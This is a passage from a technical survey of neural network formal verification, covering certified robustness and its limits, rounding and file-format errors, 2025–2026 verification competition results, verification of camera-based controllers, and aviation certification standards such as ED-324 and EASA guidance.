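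The templates help because images that differ greatly in their pixels can produce similar values deeper in the network. Building the templates takes several hours, and the method works only with incomplete verifiers. It also relies on future inputs producing values inside the network similar to those produced by the training images.

Run-time certificates can protect against an attacker whose changes to an image have a known limit. Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, and the program rejects every image whose certified radius is below ε. If the program accepts an altered image, the original lies inside the certified ball around it, so the network would have given both the same answer. The attacker therefore cannot cause a wrong answer on an image that the network would have classified correctly. If the network misclassifies 1 per cent of unaltered images, at most 1 per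 cent of images will lead to a wrong answer under attack, although the attacker may cause many rejections. The 1 per cent figure comes from ordinary testing and holds only while the unaltered images resemble the test set.

### Constant answers and correct answers

The certificate contributes nothing to that 1 per cent, because it shows only that the answer stays constant within the ball. Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate of size ε at an input x may belong to the correct class or to a wrong one, so its existence does not show whether somebody has tampered with x.

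One example is a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same class, with probability 0.75. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of about 0.34. If the data contain ten equally common classes, 90 per cent of the certified answers are wrong. Attackers can also deliberately produce certified wrong answers.

In experiments, researchers usually avoid the problem by counting a certificate only if the classifier's answer is also correct, which they can check because the test images are labelled. Ladner and colleagues report such figures for six image classifiers trained specifically for certification. The classifiers labelled 41 to 85 per cent of test images correctly, and 28 to 66 per cent both correctly and with a certificate. A car on the road has no true labels, so its computer cannot check which certified answers are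 correct.

Liu and colleagues found that misclassified inputs tend to have smaller certified radii, so a small one could warn of an error. Cullen and colleagues consider this a heuristic with no theory behind it. They think only the absence of a certificate gives a user reliable information. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, since certificates reveal where the network's answer can and cannot change.

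### When the right answer changes inside the ball

Local robustness also assumes that every input in the ball should have the same answer. Suppose a network decides only whether a car should brake, and the car has to start braking 40 metres from an obstacle. At 42 metres, the network correctly outputs "don't brake". If verification succeeds with a radius of 5 metres, it proves that the network also outputs "don't brake" at 37 metres, which is a mistake because the car should already be braking.

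The same thing happens with images if the radius is too large. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every possible image contains the same uniformly grey picture, because no brightness between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. If a network had correct certificates of that size for a 3 and an 8, it would have to label the grey picture as both. Smaller changes can also matter. In a scanned prescription, a few dark pixels may be the decimal point that distinguishes 1.5 milligrams from 15, so a network whose output stays the same when any five pixels change might give the same reading with or without the decimal point.

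Cullen and colleagues note that the nearest input with a different label may lie across a true boundary between classes. A larger certified radius is therefore an improvement only up to that boundary, and nobody knows exactly where the boundary is for photographs.

Engineers can avoid the assumption by specifying how the output should change. Collins Aerospace did this for networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. According to Ladner and colleagues, some of its specifications require robustness near known measurements. Others require the prediction to move in only one direction as certain inputs shift, or to stay in an expected range whenever the measurements lie in given ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 tasks, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. Engineers must understand what the inputs mean to write such requirements, which is easier with sensor readings than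 with pixels.

### Rounded arithmetic

Even when the specification is correct, most proofs describe a mathematical function with exact numbers, while the deployed program usually stores numbers with about seven significant digits. At this precision, the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A layer may add thousands of terms, and different processors add them in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on two machines. If the top two scores are very close, the label can change.

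Szász and colleagues showed that this can invalidate a proof. Le and Cao summarise two other studies. In 2021, Jia and Rinard presented an efficient algorithm for finding counterexamples to false robustness claims caused by rounding. In 2025, Manino and colleagues built a benchmark for such errors, and 3 per cent of the verifiers' verdicts on it were wrong.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. They scored the competing tools twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. Under the looser scoring, the number of results counted as wrong rose from 2 to 20 for the tool CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV.

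Those tools had not necessarily made mistakes. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly refutes the relaxed one. In 2026, the organisers required the input of every counterexample to satisfy the specification exactly, and they ran that input on a fixed version of the software. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not use its counterexample to penalise other tools. They concede that the answer in borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

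An engineer can specify the processor and software on which the network may run. Some verifiers also account for rounding in their own calculations, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. To cover the installed program as well, the engineer can require the proof to show that the top score leads by a margin. If rounding on the car's computer shifts each score by at most 0.0001, a proven lead of more than 0.0002 guarantees that the same score stays highest in the program. Someone still has to establish the 0.0001 limit for that computer.

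A guarantee can also fail when a network is translated between file formats. Verifiers usually receive networks in the ONNX format. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that its documentation describes the convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single vague sentence, so two programs could read the same file differently and both comply. A working group is developing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

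Ordinary bugs may be a bigger danger than rounding. In the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 955 results from the new tool Agate as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Its developer attributes some of the poor performance to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The established tool NeuralSAT had 94 such results, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

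### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The competition is also the best public record of which networks verifiers can handle. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 main-track tasks in 2025. In 2026, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The tasks differed between years, so the totals do not measure progress. The table shows some of the 2026 results.

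| Task | Inputs | Parameters | Tasks | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Databases and video streaming | 1 to 308 | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 100% |
| Malware detection | 4,000 | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 100% |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 5,376 | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 99% |
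| Digits and small colour images | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 84% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |

The ACAS Xu row shows how much verifiers have improved. Three tools now settle all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task, whereas Reluplex left five of its checks unfinished in 2017.

The overall figure of 94 per cent somewhat overstates the tools' ability, because almost a third of the tasks involve the tiny sentence classifiers. Without them, the figure is 91 per cent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits a problem into cases, settled 46 per cent of all tasks. The photograph row understates the tools' ability, because the designers of those tasks removed the images that a simple method could verify.

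Another benchmark contains hard cases from the six classifiers trained for certification, and α,β-CROWN settled 63 per cent of them. The benchmark's designer had first run the tool on 60,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It failed to finish on 5 per cent of the images overall, and on 14 per cent for one classifier. The radii ranged from 1/255 to 8/255, or one to eight steps on the usual brightness scale.

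The share of settled tasks is also a poor measure of how large the verified regions are. In the indoor benchmark, where the best tools settled 99 per cent of tasks, a typical region allows the camera to move by a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees, far less than a robot's camera shakes.

Better tools are becoming easier to build. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, settled 3,108 tasks, and the organisers recorded no wrong results from it. Ladner and colleagues report that its team built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

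### Variation with the random seed

Developers often retrain their networks, and a certificate for the old weights doesn't apply to the new ones. Even an identical training procedure can produce a network that is much harder to certify. In the study of ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, Le and Cao found the following numbers of certified images out of 100:

| Radius | Average | Standard deviation |
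|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |

The gap between the best and worst seeds reached 83 images. The effect was smaller for networks that detected frost in pictures of Mars, with a standard deviation of 5 to 12 images.

Le and Cao then looked at 11 papers that propose ways to increase certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers reported how much results varied between training runs, so some of the improvements may be luck. The comparison is not exact, because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, and results might vary less with training methods designed for certification. Repeating the experiment with those methods would settle the question.

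A company could train ten networks and install the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the seed on the test data. The objection doesn't apply to the certified images, because each proof is about the installed network, however the company chose it. It matters when the company uses the certified share to predict robustness on new images. To test this, Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and compared the networks' results on each. For the digits, the correlation was at least 0.97, so a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. For the Mars pictures, it fell as low as 0.31. The Mars networks differed less from one another, and 50 images may be too few to rank them reliably. A company that selects its network this way should estimate the certified share again on fresh images.

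### Language models

Modern language models have billions of parameters, while the largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million. Language models are also transformers, whose attention mechanism uses operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The competition includes two transformers that classify small images. Ladner and colleagues note that the designers made these transformers shallow and narrow so that verification might be feasible. The two networks have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and classify about 60 per cent of images correctly.

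The competition's only language benchmark, safeNLP, leaves the language model out of the proof. It contains two small classifiers, one for recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and one for recognising medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding, which is the classifier's only input.

The designers construct a region by taking a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and producing variants with the same meaning. They change letters or words to make some variants, and use a language model to rephrase the whole sentence for others. The region is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The best tools settled all 1,080 tasks, but proved only 418 of the properties and refuted the other 662,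 even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist attacks within such boxes.

Both verdicts are about embeddings, and neither translates directly into a statement about sentences. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. Even when the verifier proves the property, a user may phrase the question differently from all the variants, and its embedding may lie outside the box. The box could also contain a sentence with a different meaning, which would need a different label. Cordeiro and colleagues call the general problem the embedding gap, because the verifier checks numbers while people care about the objects that the numbers represent.

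Most earlier proofs about language also concerned classifiers, often of film reviews, and some covered every version of a text produced by swapping certain words. safeNLP's designers suggest using verified classifiers to filter what users send to a larger model. A box can at least approximate the requirement that a filter recognise a question however the user phrases it. Verifying a chatbot's answers would require a postcondition that defines harmful advice mathematically, which nobody knows how to write.

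## Whether camera-based systems can be specified without modelling the world

For a camera network, the precondition is usually the part of the specification that nobody can write, whereas for a chatbot it is the postcondition. An engineer can easily require the output "brake", but the rule should apply whenever a pedestrian is on the road, and no formula over pixels defines the set of images that show one.

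Camera-based systems are a problem for both sides of the dispute. A region guarantee needs a defined set of images, and a system model needs an equation that turns a pedestrian's position, the weather and the light into an image. Nobody has defined such a set or written such an equation. Specifying the whole system first does not remove the difficulty. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues concede that the constraints they derived from system-level requirements only showed engineers where to look for counterexamples, and did not amount to a specification of the network.

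### Half a pixel

The usual substitute for modelling the world is local robustness around a labelled photograph. Suppose a grey picture of a runway shows tarmac with a brightness of 0.2 and a painted centre line with a brightness of 0.9. If the camera moves so that the line shifts sideways by half a pixel, each pixel along the line's edges now shows half paint and half tarmac, and its brightness changes by 0.35 to 0.55. A robustness check that covers this second picture must therefore allow every pixel to change by at least 0.35. It then also covers a picture in which every pixel is 0.55, which is a plain grey rectangle with no line. A network that passed the check would have to report the same position for the runway and the rectangle.

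Changes in light cause nearly as much difficulty. A cloud that dims the scene by 10 per cent lowers the value of the painted pixels by 0.09, or 23 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The hard image benchmark in the 2026 competition used radii of only one to eight steps.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) argue in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel, so a ball around the image in pixel space that allows for the change is too loose to be useful. Such a ball lets every pixel vary independently, even though a camera shift or a cloud can each be described by a single number in a model of the world.

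### The embedding gap

The embedding gap between a sentence and its list of numbers also exists between a scene and its pixels. To locate it, Cordeiro and colleagues split the proof that a system is safe into three steps:

$$\Xi(f), \qquad \forall g:\ \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e), \qquad \forall h:\ \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h))$$

Here e turns things in the world into the numbers the network receives, u turns the network's output back into something meaningful, and s is the rest of the system. For an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, Ψ could be that the aircraft stays on the runway. Φ could be that the camera and network together always report its position to within a metre, and Ξ would be some property of the network's outputs for certain sets of pixels. A network verifier proves the first step. The third step resembles the dosing proof, in which a rule for one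 component keeps the whole system safe.

The middle step is new. For a controller that receives measured speeds or concentrations, e may only rescale the numbers, and the step takes a line of algebra. Even then, verifiers can end up checking meaningless inputs. If a network receives "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, they often check the whole interval between them, including values such as 0.97. This makes the property harder to prove but does no other harm.

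A camera's image depends on the scene, the light, the lens and the sensor. To prove that an input region covers every image the camera can produce when the aircraft is 3 metres left of the centre line, we have to know which images are possible from there. That knowledge is a model of the world, or at least of the part the camera sees.

Seshia and colleagues make this explicit in their definition of semantic robustness. They describe a scene by a list s of the cars, pedestrians and road features in it, and write R(s) for the image of that scene:

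$$s \approx s' \ \Rightarrow\ f(R(s)) \approx f(R(s'))$$

The network must give similar answers for similar scenes, no matter how much their pixels differ. The formula for this property is as short as the one for local robustness, but it requires R.

### Mixtures of edited photographs

The smallest step beyond a pixel ball is to build the region from edited photographs. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, do this for a network that finds 23 keypoints on a parked aircraft, from which another program calculates the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation relative to the camera). The network has 39 layers and about 657,000 parameters, and takes a 64 by 64 pixel colour image. They paste people or vehicles into copies of a photograph, then verify the network on every weighted average of the original and up to four edited copies. For lighting, they use weighted averages of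 a slightly darker and a slightly brighter copy.

The limits on pose error come from the application. At the loosest setting, the pose may be wrong by up to 10 degrees about each axis and by up to 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three directions. A linear approximation turns these limits into a joint limit on the errors of all 23 keypoints. Earlier methods limited each keypoint separately, which is stricter than necessary. Suppose the pose depends only on the gap between the two wing tips in the image, and this gap may be wrong by 2 pixels. Separate limits can allow each tip an error of at most 1 pixel. A joint limit also accepts errors that shift both tips 3 pixels to the right, because the gap stays the same.

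The network produces one heat map per keypoint and takes the brightest pixel as the keypoint's location. The verifier bounds all the heat maps that the network can produce for inputs in the region, and a solver then searches within those bounds for a set of heat maps whose brightest pixels break the joint limit. If no such set exists, the property holds. Otherwise the result is "unknown". The table gives the share of images verified, out of those whose original keypoint errors were acceptable.

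| Permitted pose error | One object beside the aircraft, separate limits | One object beside the aircraft, joint limit | Four objects overlapping the aircraft, joint limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 47.5% | 99.5% | 51.6% |
| Half | 0% | 99.0% | 46.8% |
| One fifth | 0% | 71.6% | 20.9% |
| One tenth | 0% | 10.3% | 1.9% |

Random tests at one tenth of the permitted error, with one object beside the aircraft, found no violation in 89 per cent of the images. Loose bounds may therefore explain many of the missing proofs.

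The method needs only labelled photographs, the aircraft's three-dimensional shape and the geometry of the camera, but it covers a small part of what the camera could see. Averaging a photograph with a truck and one without gives a half-transparent truck, and a truck one metre further left is outside the region unless someone pasted one there as well. The brightness proofs cover changes of at most two steps out of 255 in either direction, far less than a passing cloud causes. Like any open-loop proof, each result applies only to a single moment.

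### Scenes drawn from movable parts

If a program can draw the scene, the input region can be defined by how the scene actually changes. Estornell and colleagues treat an image as a background with cut-out objects that move or rotate according to the system's state. One of their tests uses the acrobot, a simulated robot with two linked arms. The image of the first arm rotates with its joint angle, while the image of the second rotates with its own angle and also moves with the end of the first.

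Every pixel depends on two angles, and a program bounds its value between linear formulas in those angles. The input region therefore has two dimensions, with the first angle between 45 and 50 degrees and the second between 10 and 13, although a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers. A verifier carries the formulas through the controller, a six-layer network, and then through the equations of motion, which gives a closed-loop proof from pixels to movement. The computed sets stayed useful for several time steps before they became too wide, and bounding the images took up to 26 seconds per step.

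This method has the most explicit model, since a person decides what the objects are and how each one moves. That suits the acrobot, whose images are simple computer drawings. Estornell and colleagues say that real scenes would need further guarantees that the simulation matches reality. Their method also assumes that the scene can be separated into objects, which is hard to do with shadows, puddles or glare.

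### A generator in place of the camera

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no established method could describe the range of real images a system might meet. Where nobody can write a program to draw these images, a neural network can learn to draw them from examples. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, for an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its wing. They took images from a flight simulator and shrank them to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The aircraft's control network uses each image to estimate the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ.

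The researchers trained a generator, a network that turns p, θ and two extra numbers into an image. The extra numbers account for differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The generator has four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Connecting it to the steering network produces a single network that has four inputs instead of 128 and that ordinary verifiers can handle.

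The analysis divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, computed the range of steering angles in each, and followed the aircraft from cell to cell. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the set of states it can reach shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre. This region is invariant, so the aircraft stays there once inside. A separate attempt to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway throughout was inconclusive when it started near the edge, pointing outwards.

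The theorem covers only the images that the generator can produce. Unrealistic extra images only make the proof harder, but if the generator can't produce an image that the camera could capture, the system could crash despite the proof. To estimate how much is missing, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each of their 10,000 training images. Even in the worst case, the generated image differed only slightly in the angle of the runway's edge line.

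A network can give different answers for two similar images, so a close match may not be enough. Local robustness could help. If the steering network were robust around every generated image, with a radius as large as the biggest mismatch, the proof would extend to all images within that distance. The pixel ball would then cover the camera model's error, which it is much better suited to than representing the world. Katz and colleagues leave combining the camera model with pixel noise to future work. The proof would still depend on distances measured along 200 metres of one simulated runway, without other weather or times of day.

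Akinwande and colleagues made each of the extra numbers in their generator a physical quantity, such as the lighting, so its range describes actual conditions. For colour images of a road, their generator has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in an earlier one. It also matches unseen simulator images better, with a structural similarity of 0.82 against 0.49, where 1 means identical.

They have also settled the grey version of the emergency-braking problem, including the 2,752 cells that CLIPPER left open. Of the 10,000 cells, they proved 6,536 safe and found crashes in 3,464, using 1,043 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Physics alone determines the outcome in many cells. In the model, full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 metres per second squared and drag alone at 2.53. The stopping distance v²/(2 × 7.93) exceeds the available distance in about 32 per cent of the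 starting states, so no controller could prevent a crash there. In another 39 per cent, the car would stop in time without braking. The network's decisions therefore affect whether the car crashes in only about 30 per cent of the states, which were the hard ones to prove.

The complete result uses the older grey generator, whose similarity score is only 0.45. With the better colour generator, the program has proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498, but nearly all of the rest are still unanalysed. That result also depends on a simplified perception network. The original network, with 1.73 million parameters, estimates distances more than twice as accurately, but in about ten hours the program could prove only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 for the simplified one.

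*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes a simpler generator that takes only the physical state as input and produces exactly one image for each state. This makes verification easier, but Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model leaves out the variation that makes vision hard to verify. Their own generator includes variation, but they trained it on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

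### A table of errors

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet also estimates an aircraft's position and heading from a camera, but it is much larger than the network in the generator study. It has 24 layers, and its input is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, verified neither the network nor a generator. They replaced the camera and the network together with a table of how often the network makes each mistake, which they counted on 11,108 images. This is the part of the table for heading:

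| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The table's size does not depend on the size of the network, so the method works for networks far too large for a verifier. The researchers combined the table with a simple controller and a coarse model of the aircraft's motion, then used a program to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns by more than 35 degrees. Analysing 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

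In the published model, an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight has a 27 per cent chance of turning right by mistake, mostly because the network misclassifies "straight" as "left". Once it points right, it has a 3.7 per cent chance of turning right again, which takes it past the limit. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 1 per cent chance of this failure after two decisions.

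This proof is about a Markov chain whose probabilities are estimated from a sample. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are representative and that their distribution never changes. The chain also draws a new error at each step, whereas a shadow that causes one misreading will probably still be there a moment later. The table has a zero for left headings read as right in 2,101 images, but that is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 700. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that formal proofs could rule out such mistakes, but someone would again have to define the images.

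Checks on the network itself were still useful. A run-time guard looked for patterns of neuron values associated with large errors, and the system took another picture when the guard found one. The guard accepted 82 per cent of the images, and heading accuracy on those was 76 per cent, compared with 70 per cent overall. Using the guard lowered the calculated probability of failure.

The assumption of a fixed distribution fails when the lighting changes. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, report that TaxiNet reads the heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images and 54 per cent of dark ones. A single table based on equal numbers of both would give about 73 per cent, which is wrong for either condition. They make a separate table for each condition and calculate bounds on the probability of failure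 that hold whatever order the conditions come in. An expert still has to list the conditions and supply images of each, and the bounds do not cover conditions missing from the list.

### Contracts on perception error

A contract replaces the probabilities with a limit. Suppose the camera network in the braking car always reports the distance to within 2 metres. At 20 metres per second on a dry road, the car needs 25 metres to stop and covers another 10 before its next decision. If it brakes whenever the reported distance is 37 metres or less, it stops in time, and we can calculate this without modelling the camera's images. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) automates the idea for TaxiNet. Its method first allows the network's estimates to be anything, then analyses the rest of the system to work out what has to be assumed about them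 for the aircraft to be safe.

Someone then has to show that the network satisfies the contract at every distance and for every image the camera could take there. A verifier needs a region of images for that, so the contract does not narrow the embedding gap. Tests can show only that the contract usually holds. If it holds for 99 per cent of images, a car that takes two images a second would average 72 violations an hour, and its safety would depend on whether they were isolated or consecutive. Watson and colleagues add that a contract gives no measure of safety once the network violates it. The contract's practical advantage is that its limit is in metres, so a radar measuring the same distance could reveal a violation while the car is driving.

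### What has to stand in for the camera

All of these methods use a model of the world. Only the plain pixel ball does without one, and a proof about a pixel ball cannot be stated in terms of pedestrians or runways. The models differ in how explicit their assumptions are. On the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use for world models, edited photographs and error tables are close to level 0, because most of their assumptions are implicit in the choice of images. The learned generators are at level 1, although people can read the inputs of the one by Akinwande and colleagues. The acrobot's drawing program can be fully audited, but only because its world consists of two arms.

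Verification still relies partly on guarantees over input regions, but when a generator or drawing program models the images, those regions are defined by positions, angles and lighting. Engineers can set sensible ranges for these inputs, and the model produces the corresponding pixels.

The required model is also much smaller than a simulation of the world, because it only has to describe what the camera can see in each state. But it is harder to check than a model of brakes or drug doses. The braking and dosing proofs each needed only one or two facts, and nobody has found a comparably short list of facts about images. A limit on perception error comes closest, since engineers can measure it, but the measurement holds only for the light and weather in which they made it.

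## What engineering standards and regulators ask for

Part of the case for system models is an appeal to other branches of engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues pointed to bridges, which became much safer once engineers had a better theory of them. Civil aviation is a good test of whether a machine should be approved only if there is a model that predicts its behaviour, because aviation regulators approve machines that can kill hundreds of people and publish the kinds of evidence they accept.

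### From the aircraft down to the code

Approval starts with the whole aircraft. Engineers list its functions, such as slowing down after landing, and ask what would happen if each one failed. In this hazard assessment, they grade each failure from minor to catastrophic. The grade sets an assurance level for the software and hardware, from D for minor failures to A for catastrophic ones, and higher levels require more evidence. The engineers then break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for each system, and then for each piece of software and hardware. Once the parts exist, they check the individual parts first, then the systems, and then the whole aircraft.

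The braking car can serve as an example in place of the aircraft. Its top-level requirement is to stop before the obstacle. The brakes, when fully applied, must slow the car at a rate of at least 4 metres per second squared. An engineer derives a software requirement from these two requirements. The software must command full braking whenever the distance to the obstacle is below v²/8 plus the distance covered in one control step. A single line of code can implement this, and an inspector can trace that line back to the software requirement and then to the requirement for the car.

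This process uses models, such as v²/8, but engineers can establish the braking figure on a test track and check the code by running it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the existing standards as assuming that engineers specify a system's behaviour explicitly, trace it, and verify it with deterministic tests. The premise about engineering is therefore partly right. Somebody has to analyse the whole system, since a hazard assessment is about what happens to the aircraft, but the standards don't require one mathematical model that predicts everything the aircraft does, or a proof about one.

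DO-178C, the main software standard, matters because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to comply with their binding rules. Like the other standards, it is not a law.

### The links that a trained network breaks

*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a joint review by SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE, examines whether these standards suit machine learning. Engineers call it the statement of concerns. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that the traditional methods cannot provide enough confidence on their own. The table applies its main concerns to the braking example.

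| Link | Braking software written by hand | Trained braking network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | An engineer writes down when the car must brake | Part of the intended behaviour exists only in the training data |
| Design | Another engineer can read it | Nobody can interpret the individual weights |
| Tracing | Each line of code leads back to a requirement | No weight corresponds to a requirement |
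| Test coverage | Tests have to reach every branch of the code | One test can exercise the whole network |
| Unintended behaviour | A reviewer can look for code that no requirement explains | Gaps in the data can cause it, and reviewers can't see it in the weights |
| Installed program | Engineers build it from code they have reviewed | Engineers convert it from a network trained on a different computer |

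The row on test coverage concerns how much of the code the tests run. The handwritten rule has two branches, one that brakes and one that doesn't, so a tester needs at least two tests to cover both. A network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage without showing how the network behaves on other inputs.

Region guarantees are well suited to filling this gap. A proof that the network brakes fully whenever the distance is below the limit connects the weights to a written requirement, even though nobody has interpreted the weights. It can serve some of the purposes that code review and coverage testing serve for ordinary software. But every broken link in the table concerns the component. The hazard assessment and the requirement for the whole car still apply, and a proof about the network cannot replace them.

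### The draft standard ED-324

To fill the gap, SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a standard numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In its annual report, EUROCAE (2026) calls it the first international standard to set out industry's best practices for this purpose. The working group described its seventh draft in a presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

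The draft treats the trained model and the data processing around it as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. This unit gets its requirements through the ordinary process. Its developers then have to refine the requirements, manage the training, validation and test data, train the model, verify it, and show that it still performs as it should after they convert it for the aircraft's computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to assess this last point after integration, because they can't check it on the separate pieces of software and hardware. The system-level safety assessment stays largely the same, with some additions for machine learning.

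Developers still have to begin with a hazard assessment, and they cannot use the draft if the result calls for level A or B. A network whose failure could be catastrophic would fall outside the standard, however many properties a verifier had proved. The first version also covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models whose weights no longer change in service.

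Neither the presentation nor Bezzecchi and colleagues' account lists a formal proof as compulsory. The FAA's main worry is that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. The FAA would like evidence about six characteristics of the trained model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. A region guarantee is evidence about the finished product, and it can put a firm limit on sensitivity and establish some of the intended behaviour. Expected error and confidence are statistical, so they need tests on representative data.

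The standard, ED-324, is late. EUROCAE's working-group page once gave a target date of 31 December 2025, and the presentation to the FAA in August 2025 gave June 2026. A first ballot at SAE had drawn about 1,800 comments. The latest version of the page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for the supporting information and use cases. It lists the group's next meeting for 7 December 2026. Nobody has to follow the standard yet, and publication alone would not change that, because the authorities would still have to recognise it as they did DO-178C.

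The FAA deals with applications case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial, at level D, because the pilot makes the decision. The company described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this kind of evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The FAA made no concessions for the network being one component of a larger system.

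### EASA's two operating domains

EASA set out its expectations in March 2024, in the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning. The paper is guidance for companies preparing an application, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed.

The guidance distinguishes the operational domain, which covers the conditions in which the whole system is designed to work, from the operational design domain, which refines these conditions for the learned component. The refinement is detailed enough to guide how developers select training data and monitor inputs in service. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines such domains for aircraft through parameters and categories of data, whereas developers of self-driving cars work from scenarios. Parameters suit a verifier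 better because, when they are also the network's inputs, their ranges can serve directly as the precondition P.

For the braking car, the operational domain might include wet roads. If the network's only inputs are distance and speed, its design domain might run from 0 to 50 metres and from 10 to 30 metres per second. Tyre grip would not be one of its dimensions, because the network doesn't receive it as an input. The people responsible for the whole car would still have to account for the effect of wet roads on braking, even with a proof over the entire design domain.

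EASA wants developers to verify that the trained model stays stable under small fluctuations, such as sensor noise, throughout its design domain. It has a separate objective for robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera. For this second objective, EASA called formal methods promising but said that in the research of the time they were "limited to local evaluations". It suggested a modest use for them, in which a solver finds counterexamples (inputs that fool the network) and developers add these to the training data.

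Formal methods have a stronger role when engineers turn the trained model into the program for the aircraft. EASA expects that showing this conversion has preserved the model's properties will require specialised techniques, such as formal methods. Such a check would address the rounding and file-format problems that can make the installed program differ from the function covered by a proof. EASA also asks for an analysis of how random initialisation affects training. Random initialisation is the source of the large differences that Le and Cao found between otherwise identical networks.

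Under one of EASA's coverage criteria, developers should evaluate the model's performance for every pair of design-domain parameters. Ten parameters with ten levels each form 4,500 pairs of values, and a few hundred well-chosen tests can include them all. But there are ten billion complete combinations, so those tests could easily miss a failure that needs low sun, wet tarmac and a worn centre line together. A region guarantee covering the whole domain would rule out such a failure, if a verifier could handle the network and somebody could express conditions such as low sun and wet tarmac as pixel values.

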